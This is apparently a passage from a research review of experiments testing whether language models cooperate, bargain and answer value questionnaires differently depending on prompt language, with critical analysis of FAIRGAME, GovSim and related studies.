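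These experiments suggest how large an effect to expect from a model that copied human behavior exactly. In the table, a minus sign means less cooperation from the group, or under the wording, named first. The public goods figures are percentages of the tokens or money available, and the others are shares of people or decisions.

| Comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| English-speaking cities and others, public goods without punishment (Herrmann and colleagues) | −10 |
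| The same cities, with punishment | +17 |
| North America and South and East Asia, climate game (Andre and colleagues) | +15 |
| Cultural groups, all social dilemmas (Spadaro and colleagues) | Near 0 |
| Economics graduate students and others, public goods | −29 |
| Economics majors and others, prisoner's dilemma | −22 |
| "Wall Street" and "Community" wording | About −33 |

The direction of any cultural effect is uncertain. A model that faithfully copied English-speaking people might cooperate 10 percentage points less than one that copied other people, or 15 points more, and a gap near zero would not be surprising with an anonymous partner. Reliably detecting a 10-point gap would take just under 400 decisions in each language. If a model defects far more often in English than in other languages, say by 30 points, it is probably not copying how English speakers ordinarily behave. It is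 more likely to be repeating textbook answers or misreading the rules.

The subject-matter version leads to a firmer prediction. Human choices differed by about 20 to 30 points with economics training, self-selection or wording, so a model that faithfully copies people should respond more to a new story around the payoffs than to a translation of the prompt. The bilingual experiments suggest a weaker test of the prompt-language version. A model that follows the pattern Li found should be more trusting in Chinese than in English, but give away the same amount in the dictator game in both languages.

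Models learn from what people write, however, which can differ from how people behave. Many people who write in English live outside English-speaking countries. People also write about what they find worth telling, so a forum post is more likely to describe a neighbor who refuses to pay half the cost of a fence than one who pays. Advice columns and sermons tend to make people seem more cooperative, since they describe how people ought to treat each other. These distortions could differ between languages even where behavior does not, for instance if people use one language mainly for business and another mainly for family life.

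Game theory texts may be the most misleading kind of pretraining text about how people cooperate. The standard prediction for a public goods game is that everyone contributes nothing, but Henrich and colleagues report that students typically contribute an average of 40 to 60 percent. None of the 15 societies they studied behaved as the theory of pure self-interest predicts. A model that learned the games mainly from textbook solutions could therefore defect more than any group of people it was supposed to resemble.

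## Prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games played in several languages

Language models have played the same prisoner's dilemma in up to five languages, for a total of more than 20,000 games. Their cooperation rates often differ between languages by more than the 10 or so points that might be expected if they faithfully copied English speakers and other people. However, the language in which models act most selfishly varies between models, and even between analyses in the same paper, and is seldom English. An overlapping group of researchers ran most of these games with the same software, so one badly worded prompt can affect several papers.

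### How FAIRGAME runs a game

*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) uses software of the same name to run the same game with many combinations of models, languages and instructions. The paper shows that outcomes in well-known games depend on the model, the language, and the personality and strategic knowledge that the prompt gives each agent.

A researcher supplies a configuration file with the payoffs, the number of rounds and the models, plus a prompt template for each language. In every round, the program inserts the payoffs and all earlier moves into the template, sends it to both players and looks for a choice in each reply. The prisoner's dilemma template keeps the original prison story, so the payoffs are years in prison and lower numbers are better. In this table, the player's own penalty comes first.

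| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| Player chooses B | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

Option B is cooperation. If the partner chooses A, choosing B instead of A adds 4 years to the player's sentence and takes 6 years off the partner's. If the partner chooses B, it adds 2 years to the player's sentence and takes 8 off the partner's.

The labels A and B give no moral hint, but the prompt also includes the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish" for each agent. Researchers normally run every pairing of these instructions equally often, so the resulting cooperation rate is an average over agents with opposite instructions. It does not show how a model plays without either instruction.

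### Conflicting results from similar games

Huynh and colleagues, whose 2025 paper links English to selfish play, ran two experiments in English and Vietnamese with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. The first was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which they multiplied all the penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10, with 40 games per setting. The models were not consistently more selfish in either language. Models that received lower penalties in English tended to receive higher ones in Vietnamese, and vice versa. GPT-4o and Mistral Large defected heavily in Vietnamese even when both players had the cooperative instruction.

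In the second experiment, the same models played the public goods game in groups of three for ten rounds. Cooperation in English started higher and declined gradually. In Vietnamese it often fell steeply within the first few rounds and ended lower. Huynh and colleagues suggest that English prompts may call up norms of fairness and reciprocity from the training data, while Vietnamese prompts may bring out payoff-maximising play. Elsewhere in the paper, they explain selfish play in English the opposite way. Researchers can use training text to explain either result after the fact, so neither explanation is very convincing until someone uses it to predict a result.

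The public goods samples were also small. Huynh and colleagues planned ten runs per condition, but their curves average ten runs for Mistral Large, eight for Claude and six for GPT-4o. Six runs produce 180 decisions, but decisions within a run depend on one another.

The gap between English and Vietnamese was largest, at 29 percentage points, among agents told to be cooperative. Agents told to be selfish contributed at most about 2 percent of the time in both languages with all three models. The models may therefore have followed "You are cooperative" less closely in Vietnamese, which would produce the gap without any difference in norms. GPT-4o had the widest gap. Mistral Large contributed at almost the same rate in both languages, although Huynh and colleagues conclude that English raised cooperation substantially in all the models.

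They then used their classifier to label the strategies of four models in prisoner's dilemmas in five languages. The results in the main text and the appendix conflict. In the main text, every model plays always-defect most often in Arabic, usually followed by Vietnamese, and the models cooperate more in French and Chinese. In the appendix, always-defect is most common in English, and unconditional cooperation is most common in Vietnamese. Chinese prompts favor tit-for-tat in the appendix, which Huynh and colleagues compare to a culture of mutual exchange, but in the main text they produce less tit-for-tat than prompts in most other languages.

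The paper leaves the cause of the conflict unclear. The appendix comparison does not list the models or games it combines. The stated limitations mention only English and Vietnamese, so the games in the other three languages may come from an older FAIRGAME dataset. Player order also matters. The agent named first in the prompt mostly defected throughout and the second cooperated more, so a comparison that counts only the first agent would show more defection than one that counts both.

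Ambiguous labels are a less likely cause. A classifier could easily label a game of steady cooperation as either unconditional cooperation or tit-for-tat, but ten rounds of defection fit only always-defect, because the other three strategies start by cooperating.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, reports new games in five languages. An earlier version of that paper contains two further comparisons, one in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played 1,800 ten-round games, and another in which three small open models played 3,600 games of 30 rounds.

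| Comparison | Models | Most selfish language | Least selfish language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, 2025 appendix | Not stated | English | Vietnamese |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 2025 main text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large, GPT-4o | Arabic | French |
| Public goods, 2025, two languages only | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large, GPT-4o | Vietnamese | English |
| Prisoner's dilemma, earlier 2026 version | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large, GPT-4o | Arabic (30% always defect) | English (22%) |
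| Prisoner's dilemma, earlier 2026 version | Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B | Arabic (34% always defect) | Vietnamese (10%) |

Models played most selfishly in English in only one of the five comparisons, and the models and games in that comparison are unknown. In Vietnamese, they played least selfishly in two comparisons and most selfishly in another. The results for Arabic were the most consistent, but the Arabic prompt probably had a fault.

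### Newer models and ten payoff scales

For the final version of the 2026 paper, Huynh and colleagues collected a much larger dataset over about five weeks in August and September. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20 each played against a copy of itself in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The penalties were set at ten scales, from one hundredth to 1,000 times their original values. Forty games for each combination of model, language and scale gave 10,000 pairs of players and 200,000 decisions.

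The percentages below are cooperation rates averaged over the ten scales, so each entry for a model covers 400 games. Averages over 200 games in the same data have margins of error of roughly 2 to 5 points.

| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 43 | 24 | 57 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80 | 66 | 57 | 55 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 71 | 73 | 76 | 71 | 84 |
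| Qwen3 235B | 46 | 37 | 47 | 46 | 42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 80 | 84 | 60 | 59 |
| Average | 62 | 60 | 57 | 58 | 55 |

Claude cooperated most in Chinese, GPT in English, Gemini in Arabic and Grok in Vietnamese, while Qwen's rates in Vietnamese, Chinese and English were almost equal. On average, the models cooperated slightly more in English than in any other language. GPT had the largest gap between English and Vietnamese, cooperating 23 points more in English. Grok cooperated about 10 points less in English than in Vietnamese.

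Huynh and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation among the 250 combinations came from each factor. The model alone accounted for 45.4 percent and the language alone for 1.5 percent. The pairing of model and language accounted for another 17.0 percent, meaning that a language raised cooperation in some models and lowered it in others.

This weakens the prompt-language version of the claim. As far as outsiders can tell, developers train their models on much of the same web text, so if Vietnamese text contained cooperative norms and English text selfish ones, most models should cooperate more in Vietnamese than in English. The models could still have learned different norms from different selections of text, or post-training could have hidden a shared pattern. But the main reason for blaming English text was that it seemed to explain a general tendency, and these models don't share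 one.

The whole-model version, which predicts the same play in every language, does little better. It roughly fits Qwen outside French, but not Claude or GPT, whose rates vary by more than 30 points across languages.

The payoff scale also complicates any comparison between languages. Multiplying every penalty by the same number, like switching from years to months, leaves the order of the outcomes and the best replies unchanged, but it still changed how often the models cooperated. In English, Grok cooperated 14 percent of the time at the smallest scale and 100 percent of the time when the penalties were ten times the original. Gemini 3.5 moved the other way in English, from 94 percent at the smallest scale to 53 percent at five times the original. Of the five languages tested, Gemini cooperated most in English at the smallest scale and least in English at five times the original, so an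 experimenter who used only one scale could have reported either result.

Chance is unlikely to explain swings this large, because the cooperation rate changed by at most 3.8 points when Huynh and colleagues repeated the Gemini games at four scales. Human behavior doesn't explain them well either, since people react only modestly even to large changes in real stakes. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the models may represent numbers below 1 differently from whole numbers, or that changing the numbers alters their weight relative to the rest of the prompt. Formatting seems to matter less, as printing an extra decimal place moved Gemini's rate by only about 1 point.

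### Faulty wording and misread penalties

The Arabic and Chinese templates describe the four outcomes as penalties but include an instruction to maximise reward. Huynh and colleagues kept this contradiction so that their games would match the published FAIRGAME protocol. They treat the five templates as different prompts rather than translations of one prompt, and they decline to attribute differences in cooperation to language alone. A cultural explanation would require prompts that differ only in language.

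They were less cautious in the earlier version, where they called the differences "linguistic-cultural priming" and reported that native speakers had checked that every template described lower penalties as better. If the earlier experiments used the same files as the later ones, which seems likely, the native speakers missed the error. The high share of always-defect play in Arabic may then reflect a confusing instruction.

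Mistaking the penalties for rewards could raise or lower measured cooperation. A selfish model that makes this mistake chooses B, which the analysis counts as cooperation. A generous model that makes it chooses A, which counts as defection, because the players then seem to get 6 each if both choose A and only 2 each if both choose B.

With the two faulty columns removed, Claude cooperates most in French (narrowly ahead of English), GPT in English, and Gemini and Grok in Vietnamese, while Qwen remains nearly tied between English and Vietnamese. The error therefore cannot explain the main finding that the most cooperative language depends on the model.

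The personalities assigned to the agents sometimes had the opposite of their intended effect. Qwen cooperated 7 percent of the time when prompted to be cooperative and 80 percent when prompted to be selfish. Grok also cooperated more under the selfish instruction at every scale. Claude and Gemini 3.5 did so only at the two smallest scales, where no printed penalty was larger than 1. Huynh and colleagues think the prison story probably caused the reversal, because a "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps the police. Mistaking penalties for rewards would produce the same reversal, and that mistake could happen in any language.

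Whatever the cause, a model's average cooperation rate can be misleading. Qwen's overall rate of 44 percent is the midpoint between two nearly opposite responses, so it doesn't mean that Qwen is moderately cooperative. Qwen could also have the same average in two languages while responding to its instructions very differently in each.

A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, responded as the experimenters intended, cooperating 55 to 71 points more under the cooperative instruction at every scale. Huynh and colleagues report it separately because its provider had marked it as a preview, which makes the run hard to reproduce. It seems to have understood the prompt best, and it cooperated more in English (63 percent of the time) than in Vietnamese (54 percent), so its results also don't support the idea that English makes models selfish.

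Models can misread the numbers even in a template without this fault. In the 2025 experiment, Huynh and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximise its penalties in Vietnamese when the numbers were a tenth of their original size.

The software's handling of unclear replies creates a smaller risk. If the software cannot find a choice in a reply, it asks up to two more times before recording a defection, so a model that formats its answers badly in one language will look more selfish in that language. The effect is probably minor, since the 2026 study flagged any run in which this happened in more than 2 percent of decisions. It never happened with Gemini 3.5, the only model whose individual replies are still available.

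Huynh and colleagues confirmed that the recorded penalties matched the intended game, but they did not test whether the models understood the game. A better experiment would add that test, correct the Arabic and Chinese templates, and drop the personalities. Cost is not an obstacle, since the whole 2026 study came to less than $160.

### Agents that exchange messages

In all these games, the players could communicate only through their moves. If the language of a prompt evokes norms, letting the agents write to each other in that language might strengthen the effect, because each message adds more text in it. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in Arabic, English and Vietnamese.

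This FAIRGAME study ran 4,320 prisoner's dilemmas, some lasting one round and others ten. In half of the games, each agent sent one message before every move. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the English templates. As in the other FAIRGAME studies, the prompts gave each agent a cooperative or selfish personality but didn't reveal its partner's.

Messages lowered Llama's penalties in Arabic and in most of the English games, which suggests more cooperation, but raised them in Vietnamese. Llama still cooperated most in Vietnamese on average, so communication brought its results in the three languages closer together. GPT-4o generally did slightly worse with messages in all three languages.

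Buscemi and colleagues added up both players' penalties, but this total is an imperfect measure of cooperation. With the original numbers, the total per round is 12 when both players defect, 10 when only one defects, and 4 when both cooperate. It therefore falls much more when the second player starts to cooperate than when the first does. In one of the two other versions they used, each player's penalty is 5 if both cooperate and 8 if both defect. Mutual cooperation then gives a total of 10, the same as when only one player defects.

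Buscemi and colleagues also tried the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. The pattern for Llama was reversed. In Vietnamese, messages helped it coordinate or made no difference, but in English and Arabic it often did slightly better without them. These results were unstable, partly because there were only a third as many games. If Vietnamese messages made Llama more concerned for the group in general, they should have helped in both games.

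The length of the messages adds little evidence about norms. Llama wrote about 700 to 720 characters per round in repeated Vietnamese dilemmas, compared with 650 to 680 in English and 560 to 600 in Arabic. Buscemi and colleagues attribute most of this to the languages themselves, since Vietnamese needs more characters and written Arabic usually leaves out short vowels. A count of promises, threats and appeals to fairness would be better evidence.

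### Disguising the textbook game

FAIRGAME uses the textbook prison story, so its prisoner's dilemma should be easy for a model to recognise. If the subject-matter version is right, selfish play should become less common when the game is harder to recognise. Some experiments have tested this by changing how the game is presented.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested fourteen models on realistic scenarios, with and without explicit payoffs, based on the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way and both do worst if neither does. When the payoffs were included, the models chose the Nash equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often and the option with the best total outcome 10.6 points less often. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own move, which in a single prisoner's dilemma means that both defect. When the experimenters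 removed the story from 490 prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the vast majority of the models chose the equilibrium.

The subject-matter version predicts this pattern, but part of it could come from the information in the numbers. A payoff table shows how much a player gains by defecting, while a realistic scenario may leave this vague. Even a self-interested player who had never seen a textbook could therefore defect more often after reading the table. The shift was also smaller than the gap of about 33 points that Liberman and colleagues found in people when they changed only the name of the game.

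A cleaner test keeps the payoffs fixed and changes the story. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 four games with different payoffs, each under several cover stories. The story affected GPT-3.5's choices far more than the game did. Llama 2 defected more in a prisoner's dilemma about the environment than in one about friends sharing. Recognizing the dilemma from textbooks does not easily explain that difference, because the game is the same in both stories. The difference may instead come from training text about how people behave in each situation.

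*Framing the Game* (2025) summarises this work as showing that GPT-4 based its choices mainly on the structure of the game, although it tended to sort the games into just two types. A model like this may recognise the prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs even when the story is about neighbours instead of prisoners. If it defects equally often in both stories, it could therefore still be following textbook accounts of the game. Experimenters could check for this by asking the model afterwards whether it recognises the game.

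Llama 2 defected more in Prisoner's Delight, a game where cooperation is the better choice for each player, than in the prisoner's dilemma. Lorè and Heydari took this as a sign that the model might not fully understand what justifies a move. All three models are now old, so their exact sensitivities are weak evidence about current ones.

The FAIRGAME results only partly fit the subject-matter version. In the earlier version of the 2026 paper, Huynh and colleagues told the models how many rounds they would play, and the textbook solution to such a game is to defect in every round. The classifier labeled only 26 percent of players as always-defect, though half of all players were given the selfish instruction. In most conditions the models defected more in the last two rounds, which suggests that they applied some of the textbook reasoning. The small open models did not defect more at the end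 of their longer games.

None of this yet shows whether game theory texts cause the differences between languages. To find out, an experimenter could test models on both the payoff table and the story about neighbours who share a well, in English and in Vietnamese. If models defect more in English because it has more game theory textbooks, the gap between the languages should be large for the table and small for the story. If everyday norms cause the gap, it should be at least as large for the story as for the table.

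## Bargaining, shared resources and evolving populations in several languages

In the games covered so far, a model usually picks one of two options and rarely gets to talk. The norms of a language have more chances to show when models bargain or manage a shared resource for months. Such games have produced some clear differences between languages, but few of those differences go in the direction the claim about English predicts.

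### A fishing game in Japanese

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource that grows back. In the fishing version, the lake starts with 100 tonnes and works like the one in the earlier example, so the five agents can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, learn what everyone took, and discuss it in ordinary language. The game lasts 12 months unless the stock falls below 5 tonnes and the fishery collapses. A group that keeps to the safe catch for all 12 months takes 600 tonnes.

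Few models in 2024 kept the shared resource going for the full 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53 percent of runs across three versions of the game. Piatti and colleagues attributed most failures to models not working out the long-term effects of their catches, so an early collapse is weak evidence of selfishness.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing game in English and then ran it with Japanese instructions. They chose Japanese because they regarded Japanese culture as collectivist, and they hypothesised that the language would make agents more cooperative. They made this prediction before seeing the results, so the results could have contradicted it.

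In the table, efficiency is the group's total catch as a percentage of 600 tonnes. Equality is 100 when all five agents catch the same amount, and overuse is the percentage of individual catches that exceed the sustainable amount.

| Model | Language | Months survived | Efficiency | Equality | Overuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | English | 12 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Japanese | 12 | 71.5 | 98.3 | 0 |
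| GPT-4o | English | 12 | 59.4 | 98.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Japanese | 11 | 72.8 | 95.8 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | English | 1 | 16.7 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Japanese | 1 | 17.8 | 54.4 | 60 |

Curvo and colleagues saw no significant differences between the languages and concluded that the results contradicted their hypothesis. This fits the survival times, but efficiency fell by 28 points for DeepSeek-V3 and rose by 13 for GPT-4o. Neither model overfished in either language, so the lower scores mean that the group caught fewer fish than it safely could have. The agents may have been cautious or miscalculated the safe catch.

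Some of these numbers are uncertain because the paper reports them inconsistently. A separate table of differences gives DeepSeek-V3's drop as 19.3 points, and a figure caption lists GPT-4o's survival in Japanese as 12 months instead of 11. The overuse score supports the caption, since no agent ever took more than the sustainable amount and the lake therefore couldn't have collapsed.

GPT-4o-mini's scores show why equality alone is a poor measure of cooperation. In English, its five agents each took 20 tonnes in the first month, an equal split that emptied the lake. In Japanese, their catches were very uneven. About two in five were within the sustainable limit, but the others were large enough to ruin the fishery anyway. This mix could reflect restraint by some agents, or just less consistent play.

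The game also left little room for the predicted improvement. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o already survived all 12 months in English, and Curvo and colleagues included them mainly to check whether Japanese made good players worse. They expected any improvement to appear in GPT-4o-mini, but its agents emptied the lake before exchanging any messages, so any norms that a conversation in Japanese might have evoked could not affect the outcome.

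A mixed group would avoid this problem. Curvo and colleagues also did three runs in English with a group of three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, which survived 3, 4 and 12 months. The GPT-4o-mini agents overfished at first and cut back after talking to the others. The same group could do noticeably better or worse in Japanese.

Changes to the English prompt affected GPT-4o-mini much more than the switch to Japanese. The model survived all 12 months after Curvo and colleagues added a sentence warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. It also survived when they replaced the fishing game with a mathematically equivalent one in which agents had to clear household trash. It therefore probably failed in the fishing game because it didn't look ahead, rather than because of selfish norms.

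The Japanese results come from at most five runs per model, with no measure of how much the runs differed. Curvo and colleagues machine-translated the instructions with DeepL and had no native speaker to check the translation. They also note that Japanese may make up only a small part of the models' training text, and suggest using a model trained mainly on Japanese. LLM-jp-3 comes closer to this, with pretraining text that Takase and Honda estimate is about 36 percent Japanese.

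The premise of the prediction is also doubtful. Curvo and colleagues cite the opening chapter of *Cultural Stereotype and Its Hazards* (2024) as their source for Japanese collectivism, but that chapter argues that such descriptions rest mostly on casual observation. The book's next chapter, *Psychological Studies* (Takano, 2024), reviewed 48 comparisons and found that Japanese people were no more collectivist than Americans. If Japanese text is no more collectivist than English text, the prompt-language version also predicts similar play in both languages.

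### Bargaining in Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi

*The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) covers more languages and many more games. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku negotiated with one another in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi. In each language, every pair of models played each of three games 30 times, then another 30 times with the roles swapped, for a total of 4,320 games.

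Sinha and colleagues kept the rules in English and set the bargaining language with one added line, such as "You speak and bargain only in Punjabi." The models used the required language in about 90 to 98 percent of their turns. Keeping the rules in English avoids translation errors, but the English games had no equivalent line, so the extra instruction could account for some of the differences between English and the other languages. Telling the models to bargain only in English would have controlled for this.

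In the ultimatum game, the players decided how to divide 100 units. In the buy-sell game, the buyer's highest acceptable price was 20 units above the seller's lowest, and the players bargained over that gap. In the resource exchange game, two players with different stocks of two resources could trade them. An asterisk marks a difference from English that remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, which reduces the risk of mistaking chance differences for real ones.

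| Measure | English | Hindi | Gujarati | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum: opening offer | 43.3 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 38.0* |
| Ultimatum: acceptance rate (%) | 93.1 | 88.3 | 84.4* | 86.7* |
| Buy-sell: seller's gain, out of 20 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| Buy-sell: rounds of negotiation | 3.09 | 3.04 | 3.31 | 3.42* |
| Resource exchange: units traded | 16.1 | 18.7* | 18.8* | 18.6* |

In English, the average opening offer was close to the 44 percent typical of people in industrial societies. Punjabi offers were 5.4 units lower, or about 0.4 standard deviations. If Indian languages elicited more generous norms than English, the Punjabi offers should have been higher.

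The lower acceptance rates are harder to interpret, because more rejections could just as easily reflect a stronger concern for fairness as less cooperation. In Punjabi, the lower offers may explain some of the rejections. In Gujarati, the average offer was almost the same as in English, but offers varied more, so responders probably received more low ones. Giving responders identical offers in every language would show whether their standards differ.

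Sinha and colleagues repeated the ultimatum game with three other wordings of the language instruction. Two were English paraphrases, and the third was in the bargaining language. The table gives the acceptance rates in percent.

| Wording | English | Hindi | Gujarati | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 88.3 | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| First paraphrase | 93.3 | 87.5 | 78.3 | 70.0 |
| Second paraphrase | 93.3 | 89.2 | 73.3 | 75.8 |
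| In the bargaining language | 91.9 | 83.7 | 75.3 | 68.9 |

Acceptance was significantly lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English under every wording, which makes this the most solid result in the paper. The size of the difference is much less certain, since the gap between English and Punjabi ranged from 6 to 23 points. The Punjabi acceptance rate alone varied by 18 points across wordings, though Sinha and colleagues call the effect of wording modest.

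Two other results were less robust. Opening offers were lowest in Punjabi under every wording, but the difference from English was significant in only one of the three repeats. With the original wording, ultimatum negotiations took about half a round longer in all three Indian languages than in English, but they were significantly shorter than in English when the instruction was in the bargaining language.

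Weak skill in Gujarati and Punjabi could explain the rejections at least as well as culture. Far more text exists online in Hindi than in either language, and Hindi acceptance rates stayed closest to the English ones. A cultural explanation would have to account for why models learn to turn offers down from Gujarati and Punjabi text but not from Hindi text. Sinha and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence about real speakers of these languages.

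In the buy-sell game, the average price differed between languages by only about 1 unit out of 20, and none of these differences was significant. The choice of model mattered far more. In English, GPT-4o gained 19 to 20 units as a seller, while GPT-3.5 gained less than 1. The analysis covers 350 of the 360 planned games in English but only 308 in Punjabi. If the missing games were failed negotiations, the 99 percent acceptance rate reported for Punjabi is too high.

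In the resource exchange game, which Sinha and colleagues describe as cooperative, models traded about 16 to 17 percent more in each Indian language than in English. The players' average final holdings add up to 60 units in every language, so the extra trade did not leave the pair with more and does not clearly support the prompt-language version. It may reflect a willingness to explore deals, or just larger swaps of equal amounts.

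### Strategies that evolve

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (2026) simulates how strategies spread through a population. Fifty GPT-4o agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in a network, each following a strategy written as a prompt in English, French or Hindi. The strategies then replicate and mutate over 100 generations.

Cooperation survived in all three languages, but the Hindi populations drifted toward defection. The French populations were the most volatile, and the English populations kept a balanced mix of strategies. If English carried unusually selfish norms, the English populations should have drifted toward defection instead.

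Cooperation also depended on the shape of the network. It was highest in scale-free networks, where a few agents have many connections and most have few. It fluctuated widely in networks where every agent was connected to all the others or to a single hub.

A small difference between languages can produce a drift toward defection over 100 generations. Suppose half of the strategies in a population are selfish, and selfish strategies leave 2 percent more copies per generation than the rest. After 100 generations, the ratio of selfish to other strategies grows about sevenfold (1.02 to the power of 100), so 88 percent are selfish. A bias this small would be hard to detect in a single game.

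Chance can have a similar effect in a small population. If 50 agents copy strategies at random, without mutation, and two strategies are equally successful, one takes over completely after about 70 generations on average. The Hindi drift is therefore good evidence of a language effect only if it recurs across many separate populations.

Mutation could also produce a language effect without any difference in norms. For example, an agent's strategy might be to retaliate once and then forgive. If mutations damaged the part about forgiveness more often in Hindi than in English, the Hindi population would become harsher over time. Replaying the final Hindi strategies in English translation would help show whether the strategies themselves had become more selfish or GPT-4o was playing them more selfishly in Hindi.

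The results for Hindi also differ between games. In the ultimatum game, opening offers were slightly higher in Hindi than in English, though not significantly. GPT-4o took part in both experiments, so the results do not fit a simple account in which Hindi makes it more selfish or more generous.

### Emotional prompts in English and Russian

Mozikov, Severin and colleagues (2024), in *EAI*, reported that a model's main pretraining language affects its play, but they were measuring responses to emotion. They told each model that it was angry, disgusted, afraid, happy or sad, then checked whether its decisions shifted in the same direction as people's do when they feel the same emotion.

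One study compared GPT-3.5 with GigaChat, a multilingual model whose main language is Russian. Each model made offers in the dictator and ultimatum games under five emotions, giving ten shifts in offers per language to compare with human shifts. GPT-3.5 matched the human direction in six of ten cases in English and four in Russian, while GigaChat matched it in three in English and seven in Russian.

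This pattern fits the idea that models respond to emotion more like humans do in their main language. But there are only ten comparisons per language, so the pattern could disappear if a few results changed. GPT-3.5 and GigaChat also differ in many ways besides their pretraining text.

These scores measure whether emotions shift a model's offers in the same direction as people's, not how much the model cooperates. In the human experiments that Mozikov and colleagues used, sadness raised offers and happiness lowered them. A model could therefore keep 95 percent of the money on average and still get a perfect score, as long as its small offers rose with sadness and fell with happiness.

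The offers show no consistent language effect. In the dictator game, GPT-3.5 gave away 33 percent in English and 47 percent in Russian, while GigaChat gave 49 percent in English and 36 percent in Russian. GPT-4 gave half in both languages. Mozikov and colleagues describe such figures as averages over all the emotions, but the English figures for GPT-3.5 match those from a run in the appendix that used no emotion. Because it is unclear what the offers represent, they are a poor basis for comparing baseline generosity.

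The Chinese results have a similar problem. GPT-4o's entries for Chinese and Arabic are identical throughout, which suggests a copying error. Other models differed widely in how language affected their giving in the dictator game. GPT-3.5 gave more in Chinese than in English (44 percent versus 33), GPT-4 gave less (28 versus 50), and Command R+, a multilingual model from Cohere, gave 4 percent in Chinese and about half in English. By contrast, the bilingual people in Li's experiment gave similar amounts in both languages.

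### Predicted and observed directions

The predictions below extend the hypothesis that Curvo and colleagues tested in Japanese. They assume that text from a collectivist culture leads to more cooperative play than English text does. The table treats Japanese and the three Indian languages as collectivist, although Takano's review casts doubt on this for Japanese. The prediction is unclear for measures where cooperation has no obvious meaning.

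| Measure, compared with English | Predicted | Observed | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing in Japanese: survival | Longer | No longer for any model | No |
| Fishing in Japanese: efficiency | Higher | Higher for GPT-4o, lower for DeepSeek-V3 | Mixed |
| Ultimatum: opening offers | Higher | Lower in Punjabi, similar in Hindi and Gujarati | No |
| Ultimatum: acceptance | Unclear | Lower in Gujarati and Punjabi | Unclear |
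| Buy-sell: division of the gain | Unclear | No significant difference | Unclear |
| Resource exchange: volume | Higher, if trade counts as cooperation | Higher in all three Indian languages | Yes, with no gain for the pair |
| Evolving populations: Hindi | More cooperation | Drift toward defection | No |
| Evolving populations: French | Unclear | More volatile | Unclear |
| Emotional shifts: Russian | Nothing about cooperation | More human-like for GigaChat, less for GPT-3.5 | Does not apply |

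A different assumption about culture would reverse some of these predictions. In the climate game that Andre and colleagues ran in 125 countries, people in South and East Asia cooperated less than people in North America. A model that copied this behavior should cooperate less in Hindi and Punjabi, which is what the evolving populations and the opening offers suggest. But it should also have made lower offers in Gujarati, where offers were almost the same as in English. Researchers can test the prompt-language version only if they first measure the norms in each language's text.

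All the models in these games date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may play differently. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write strategies as algorithms, which made it possible to simulate groups of several hundred agents. When the agents put individual gain first, more recent models tended to produce worse outcomes for the group than older ones.

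## Value questionnaires and moral dilemmas in several languages

A model that defects more in one language may have misread the payoffs. Value questionnaires avoid this problem because they ask questions without payoffs, such as whether people should stand by their group, so they offer a second way to look for norms attached to a language. They support the claim about English somewhat better than the games do, because models' answers in English are often slightly more individualistic. However, the format of a questionnaire can produce a difference that small even when the norms are the same.

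### GPT-4 and ERNIE in English and Chinese

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found the clearest contrast. They gave GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, seven psychological tasks in English and Chinese. Four tasks measured social orientation, which is close to individualism versus collectivism. Three measured cognitive style, meaning whether someone reasons mainly from rules and individual traits or from context and relationships.

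| Task | What the model did | Answers in Chinese, compared with English |
|---|---|---|
| Three agreement scales | Rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" | More collectivist |
| Overlapping circles | Picked a pair of circles to show how close a person is to family or colleagues | More overlap |
| Attribution | Rated whether personality or circumstances caused someone's behavior | More weight on circumstances |
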